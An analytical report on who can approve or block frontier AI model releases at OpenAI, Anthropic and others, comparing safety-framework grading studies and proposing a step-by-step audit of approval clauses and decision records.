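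Anthropic was cautious in April, but it was not always slower than OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August, days before OpenAI announced its pauses, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were good enough to continue without slowing down. Anthropic announced its own six-week delay in November. At both companies, the timing seems to have depended more on what executives believed about their latest model than on a clause that forced them to stop.

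Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a comparable case in which its governance body refused or delayed a release. The nearest documented example at Google comes from a different research group. In May 2022, Google researchers presented an image generator called Imagen but declined to release its code or a public demonstration, citing possible misuse and harmful content in the training data. They did not name an approver, and Google had no frontier safety framework at the time. The lack of later examples could mean that Google DeepMind's governance body has never refused a release, that staff fix problems before seeking its approval, or that the company doesn't discuss its refusals.

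### When real authority differed from the formal right

The Indian test closely fits Aghion and Tirole's account of authority. The joint safety board had the right to decide but did not know a decision was needed, so the people who knew made it. Earlier information would have helped the board exercise its right.

Before the Hugging Face break-in, two employees warned the executives, who had the authority to act but preferred to keep to the schedule. The employees and executives had different priorities, so telling the same executives again would probably have changed little. The employees needed to be able to take their warning to someone else with the power to stop a test.

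OpenAI's board faced a different problem in 2023, when Sam Altman's supporters threatened to leave after the directors fired him. In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, a principal who knows the facts can overrule the agent without repercussions. A board that expects such threats may avoid using its strongest powers, even when nobody disputes that it has them. Approval before a launch is less exposed to this pressure because hundreds of employees are unlikely to resign over a two-week delay.

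In the decisions about Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI's management had the formal right, the information and the willingness to wait. These cases are evidence against the view that executives will release anything profitable. However, both came within three months of an accident that had embarrassed the company around the world, which gave executives strong reason to be careful. According to Basu, Altman said in late September that OpenAI would also postpone its public offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". The reported emails are among the few pieces of evidence about what OpenAI's executives did before anything had gone wrong, and they suggest that executives were less willing to wait.

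### Why successful refusals are hard to find

When someone successfully blocks a release, the public usually never learns that anyone objected, because the company keeps the model internal or releases it a few weeks later with better safeguards. Failures of the approval process are more likely to become public through victims, investigators or angry employees.

Suppose, hypothetically, that approvers stop or delay 20 unsafe releases and fail to stop 5. If the public hears about one in ten of the successes and four in five of the failures, it will know of 2 successes and 4 failures. Approval rights will seem to have worked in a third of cases, although they worked in 80%.

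In a Fortune (2025) interview, Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's four-person Safety and Security Committee (SSC), discussed its authority to halt releases. *Who Is Zico Kolter*, a profile on a technology website, notes that he declined to say whether the SSC had ever blocked a release, citing confidentiality. The two delays the committee had requested became public only because Kolter had to testify in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI likewise confirmed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra after The Wall Street Journal had reported it.

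Companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy, but those reasons don't require them to hide how often their approvers refuse approval. Staff may speak more freely to a committee if their objections will stay private, and a detailed account of why a model failed could help someone misuse a similar one.

The public record can also make approval rights look better than they are. Companies like to announce delays that make them seem responsible, as OpenAI did with Astra in August and Anthropic did soon after its shares began trading. But if a chief executive overrules a safety officer and nothing goes wrong, nobody outside the company may hear about it. Without knowing how many such cases there are, outsiders can't use the published ones to estimate how often an approval right succeeds. Companies could make that estimate possible by publishing, perhaps a year later and without naming the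 models, how many times each approver refused or delayed a model and how often somebody overruled them.

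## How to audit an approval clause

Outsiders rarely see an AI company decide whether to release a model, but they can read its safety framework. The text usually shows who is supposed to decide, and it also shows which questions only the company's records could answer. Researchers have published several methods for grading these frameworks, but they mostly measure how much a framework covers, and a framework can cover a great deal while leaving every decision to one executive.

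### What existing grades measure

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed a general method for grading frameworks when only four companies had published one. A grader asks whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, whether the company will follow it, and whether outsiders can check. The rubric divides these questions into seven criteria and 21 indicators, and each criterion gets a grade from A to F. Some indicators are related to approval rights, such as whether the people who carry out the framework are protected from interference by the product team, but none covers whether anyone can stop a release. The paper applies the rubric only to invented frameworks, as examples.

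*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* applied a more detailed method to real documents. Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria and gave a reason for each of the 780 scores. A firm commitment scored higher than a phrase like "we may consider". Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

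High scores in this study don't necessarily mean that anyone can block a decision. OpenAI got 90% for its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), even though the CEO can reject the group's advice or decide without it. It also got 90% for board oversight, because its board can reverse a decision. The South Korean internet company Naver got the same 90% because its board or risk committee makes the final decision, which is a stronger right. Yet Naver's overall score was 10%, the second lowest.

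Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined power more directly in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They asked how strongly version 2 of the framework pushes OpenAI's leadership, the SAG, and the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) towards or away from an action. Their strongest categories are "demand" and "refuse", which nobody can work around. The weaker ones are "request", "encourage", "discourage" and "allow".

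One analysis of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework found that it requests evaluations in only 3 of 24 categories of AI risk and demands them in none. The framework allows the CEO to reject the recommendations of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The analysis uses the label "refuse" only once, because the framework doesn't let the SAG block a leadership decision by withholding its advice.

This method shows how differently a company can treat different people in one document. But Coggins and colleagues also argue that the framework can't demand anything because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". By that reasoning, all voluntary policies look equally weak, whether the company wrote "must" or "may". An auditor learns more by recording the wording separately from the means of enforcement.

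The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) looks at companies' conduct as well as their promises. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, partly through a survey that five of them answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. Anthropic got a C+ overall (2.66, where an A is 4), OpenAI a C (2.28) and Google DeepMind a C (2.01), while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

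Anthropic's B for governance and accountability was the highest grade in that area, but three of the four indicators concern whistleblowing and only one concerns company structure. The index's written recommendations are more informative about approval rights. The index urges OpenAI to end leadership's power to override the SAG, and says it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

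The Future of Life Institute still featured this edition on its home page in early December. This edition is the only one of the four publications to grade companies on evidence from 2026. The SaferAI study scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February.

### A procedure for one clause

An auditor can combine these methods and apply them to a single clause.

1. Choose a date and collect every document in force on it, including safety frameworks, legal compliance frameworks, charters, contracts, agreements with governments and laws. Record the version numbers, and list any relevant documents that exist but are not public.
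2. Copy the clause word for word and divide it into actor, verb, object, condition, timing and remedy. Write "none" if a part is missing, however obvious the answer seems.
3. Follow every definition and cross-reference, and note which document fills each gap.
4. Ask these questions about whoever holds the role:
   - What happens if they say no, or don't respond?
   - Who can override them?
   - Who appoints and removes them?
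   - Where does their information come from?
   - Who can amend the clause?
   - Who can enforce it?
5. Ask a second person to repeat steps 2 to 4 without seeing the first set of answers. List the disagreements, and the document or record that would settle each one.

This audit takes its fixed date from the AI Safety Index, its close attention to wording from the SaferAI study, and its separate reading of the document for each party from Coggins and colleagues. The questions about appointment and information extend the rubric's indicators on autonomy and resources. The questions about silence and amendment are additions, because the published methods barely cover those topics.

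The date matters because roles change quickly. Coggins and colleagues wrote in 2025 that OpenAI's CEO helped lead the SSC, which they thought compromised its independence. Their source was a 2024 announcement from when OpenAI first formed the committee. By September 2024, OpenAI had reorganised it under Zico Kolter, without the CEO. Choosing a date and checking the committee's membership on that date would have avoided the error.

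### Who approves a model under OpenAI's legal framework?

Suppose the auditor chooses 1 September 2026, the day OpenAI rated Astra Critical. The *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 was then OpenAI's legal compliance document, and version 2 of the Preparedness Framework was still in use. The auditor also needs California's SB 53, the EU's code of practice, and OpenAI's 2025 memorandum with California's attorney general. The auditor lists two documents that outsiders can't read: the contract that sets out the SSC's approval right, and the full version of the framework that OpenAI prepared for the EU.

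Section 2.5 of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers accepting residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards. If that risk is within acceptable levels, "the model may be approved for continued development and internal use" and "may be deployed".

| Part | What section 2.5 provides |
|---|---|
| Actor | None |
| Verb | "May be approved" for development and internal use; "may be deployed" for release |
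| Object | A model |
| Condition | Residual risk is within acceptable levels, with appropriate safety margins |
| Timing | None |
| Remedy | If the risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further safeguards have reduced it enough |

The clause does not say who may approve continued development, and "may" does not make that approval necessary. If the risk is too high, OpenAI must not deploy the model, but section 2.5 does not expressly require it to stop developing the model or using it internally. "Deployed" could include some internal use, since the framework elsewhere mentions models deployed internally, but section 2.5 treats internal use and deployment as separate.

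Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework, which section 6 cites for "additional detail about our deployment governance", fills most of the first gap. It makes the CEO, or a person the CEO designates, responsible for all final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks" and deciding whether to deploy. The SAG first assesses the residual risk and makes a recommendation. Both documents use "residual risk" for what somebody must accept, which is good evidence that they describe the same decision. The approver is therefore most likely the CEO or the CEO's designee.

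This answer is more certain for releases than for the two activities whose approval section 2.5 expressly mentions. The cross-reference is about deployment governance, so it may not extend to continued development. Appendix B covers "all final decisions", but it describes how OpenAI carries out the Preparedness Framework, which omits some risks that the legal framework covers, such as manipulation. The CEO would probably decide whether to accept those risks too, but neither document establishes that.

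The memorandum could also change the answer. If the SSC's approval right covers the decision, the CEO's approval is necessary but not sufficient. Someone who read only the two frameworks would conclude that the board can reverse the CEO's decision afterward, and would miss that the SSC, a committee, may have to agree beforehand. The Irish company that supplies OpenAI's models in Europe adds further uncertainty, because its directors have "oversight" of the same risks.

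The auditor can now ask what happens if the approver refuses or doesn't respond. If the CEO refused to let staff continue developing a model, they would presumably obey because the CEO runs the company. Section 2.5 adds nothing to that authority. If the CEO didn't respond, Section 2.5 wouldn't require development to wait, but a release would have to wait because Appendix B requires somebody to make the deployment decision.

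The board can overrule or dismiss the CEO. The CEO appoints the SAG's members to one-year terms, so an adviser who often recommends against releases could be gone within a year without being dismissed. The SAG's chair makes any final decisions the group needs.

Most of the CEO's information comes from reports that staff prepare for the SAG. In section 2.5, OpenAI commits to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what could undermine that reasoning. Recommendations from the SAG and outside experts inform this justification "as available and appropriate". If that phrase covers the SAG as well as the experts, OpenAI could complete the justification without a recommendation from either.

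The CEO could easily change the approver by amending Appendix B, though the board can reverse the amendment. An auditor should also check that the roles named in a document still exist. OpenAI's legal framework lets a "Head of Preparedness" propose updates, but OpenAI divided the Preparedness team's work among several other teams in July 2026.

California's attorney general can enforce the legal framework but would struggle to enforce this clause. Suppose a research manager kept developing a model without asking the CEO. Even if the reference to Appendix B were binding, the attorney general would have to argue that "may be approved" implies a duty to get approval. Releasing a model with unacceptable risk would be a clearer violation, but OpenAI decides which risks are acceptable.

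OpenAI could fix most of this with two sentences: "The CEO or a named designate must approve continued development and internal use in writing before either begins. Without that approval, the work stops." A third sentence could state whether the SSC must also agree. These additions would let an employee or a regulator tell whether somebody had broken the rule, without giving the CEO any new power.

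### The same questions for Anthropic and California

Two other clauses in force on 1 September 2026 have different gaps: the marginal risk rule in section 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the duty under California's SB 53 to follow a published safety framework.

| Question | Anthropic's marginal risk clause (version 3.4, July 2026) | SB 53's duty to follow a framework |
|---|---|---|
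| Actor | The board and the trust | A large frontier developer |
| Verb | Must give "explicit approval" | Must publish and follow |
| Object | A Risk Report | The developer's own framework |
| Condition | Marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead | Over $500 million in annual revenue, and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Timing | No deadline | Since 1 January 2026 |
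| Remedy | None stated | Up to $1 million per violation |
| What if the actor says no? | The report lacks a required approval; the clause implies that the decision cannot go ahead | The developer breaks the law |
| What if the actor doesn't respond? | The same, because approval must be explicit | Failing to act may itself be a violation |
| Who can override the actor? | Nobody, for a single report | Nobody at the company can waive the duty |
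| Who appoints and removes the actor? | The trust elects most directors; trustees elect their successors | Not applicable to a company; its board appoints the CEO |
| Where does the information come from? | Management's report, staff comments and any outside comments | Mostly the developer's own tests |
| Who can amend the clause? | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose; the board approves after consulting the trust | The legislature can change the duty; the developer can rewrite the framework |
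| Who can enforce it? | The board, against management; no outsider, unless Anthropic's legal framework contains the same rule | California's attorney general |

Anthropic's wording is much better than OpenAI's because it names the approvers and because the word "explicit" prevents management from treating silence as consent. But the directors and trustees approve a report, and the clause doesn't specify when they must approve it. If they refused after a model was already on sale, they would have a strong argument that Anthropic must withdraw it, but no sentence requires Anthropic to do so.

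SB 53 designates an enforcer but no approver. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what legally counts as violating a framework remains unclear. If Anthropic's clause were in the company's legal framework, an attorney general could enforce it far more easily than section 2.5 of OpenAI's framework.

### Where auditors could disagree

Two careful people can interpret the same sentence differently. Coggins and colleagues concluded that OpenAI's framework "encourages" the release of models with Medium capabilities, because OpenAI had deleted the Medium level. Another reader could reasonably choose "allows", since removing a restriction on a release is different from recommending it. Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that many of their criteria are hard to measure objectively and may produce inconsistent scores.

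Simple agreement rates can hide this problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two auditors sort 40 clauses into approval rights and advisory roles, and agree on 34, or 85%. If each calls 80% of the clauses advisory, they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining possible agreement they achieved, which here is (0.85 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.53. That is only moderate agreement, so the auditors should discuss the six disputed clauses before publishing a total.

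Averages lose information in a similar way. The Future of Life Institute averages its seven experts' grades and keeps the individual ones confidential. Seven Cs average 2.0, but so do three As, one C and three Fs, so readers can't tell whether the experts agreed that a company is mediocre or disagreed sharply. Confidentiality may make experts more candid, but the institute could publish the range of grades without naming anyone.

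Small differences between companies also mean little. In the SaferAI study, Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, raising three of OpenAI's scores from 25% to 50% would add about 1.2 points and reverse the order. The researchers do weight their criteria, but the example shows how few judgements separate the two companies. Several people reviewed the scores for consistency, and readers can use the published reasons to challenge any score. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third.

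Two assessments that use different methods can rank companies differently without either being wrong. The SaferAI study gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, a website that scores AI companies' safety practices, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI graded only the written frameworks, in which Meta made more explicit commitments. Other assessments also count published safety research and reports on individual models.

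Careful reading can't make up for a missing document. The White House's unpublished framework for reviewing frontier models, which Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) discuss in *AISN #79*, is an extreme case, because an auditor can't even begin step 2. The correct entry for such a document, or for the contract behind the SSC's approval right, is "unknown", because a score of zero would wrongly imply that no right exists.

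### Records that would show who decided

A company can also ignore its own policy. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but in July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card, a published summary of a model's tests and behaviour. A draft of the framework had contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. xAI published the final version in August without them. The SaferAI study, which describes the case, can penalise the vague final text but does not score whether a company keeps its promises. Companies are also sometimes more careful than their policies require.

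Dated approvals would show whether the approver agreed before the decision took effect. If an executive signed an approval for internal use on 3 March, but access logs show that employees began using the model on 28 February, the approval right failed despite the signature. Comparing dates in this way would have exposed Microsoft's GPT-4 test in India, which the joint safety board approved only afterwards. If the CEO can delegate a decision, the approval file should also contain the delegation, with its date and limits.

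OpenAI promises to document the reports that go to the SAG, along with the group's decision and reasoning. Employees may request a summary of the test results and the recommendation. The framework contains no similar promise to record who in leadership made the final decision, or when. OpenAI commits to publishing its reasoning for major deployments, but an explanation written as "we" doesn't identify the approver.

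Minutes can show what approvers knew. If directors received a 200-page report the evening before they approved a release, they probably relied on management's summary. Kolter testified that the SSC "requested" two delays, and minutes would help show whether the company treated those requests as binding. But people write minutes knowing that a court may read them, so a short entry such as "the committee discussed the risks" proves very little.

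A log of dissent would record who objected, on what evidence, who answered, and whether the decision changed. An auditor could then tell whether a safety officer had never objected or had often objected and been overruled. Staff outside the formal process should be able to add to the log, because the two OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in had no official part in the decision. A log could also make people more cautious about what they say, which is a good reason to show it to an auditor and not to the public.

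Whistleblower reports can reveal what the other records leave out, since an executive who skips a required approval is unlikely to record doing so. Anthropic promises to document every report of a possible breach of its policy, but doesn't state whether the third party that reviews its procedures each year will see these reports. If the reviewer had access to them, it could start with the approvals that staff thought had gone wrong, which should be more productive than checking a random sample.

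The company keeps all these records itself and could alter them after an accident. To guard against this, it could send an outside body a digital fingerprint of each approval or objection on the day it is made. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone edits the document, and it reveals nothing about the model. An auditor could later compare the original with the fingerprint to check that nobody had backdated or rewritten it, but could not tell whether the approver had read the evidence before signing.
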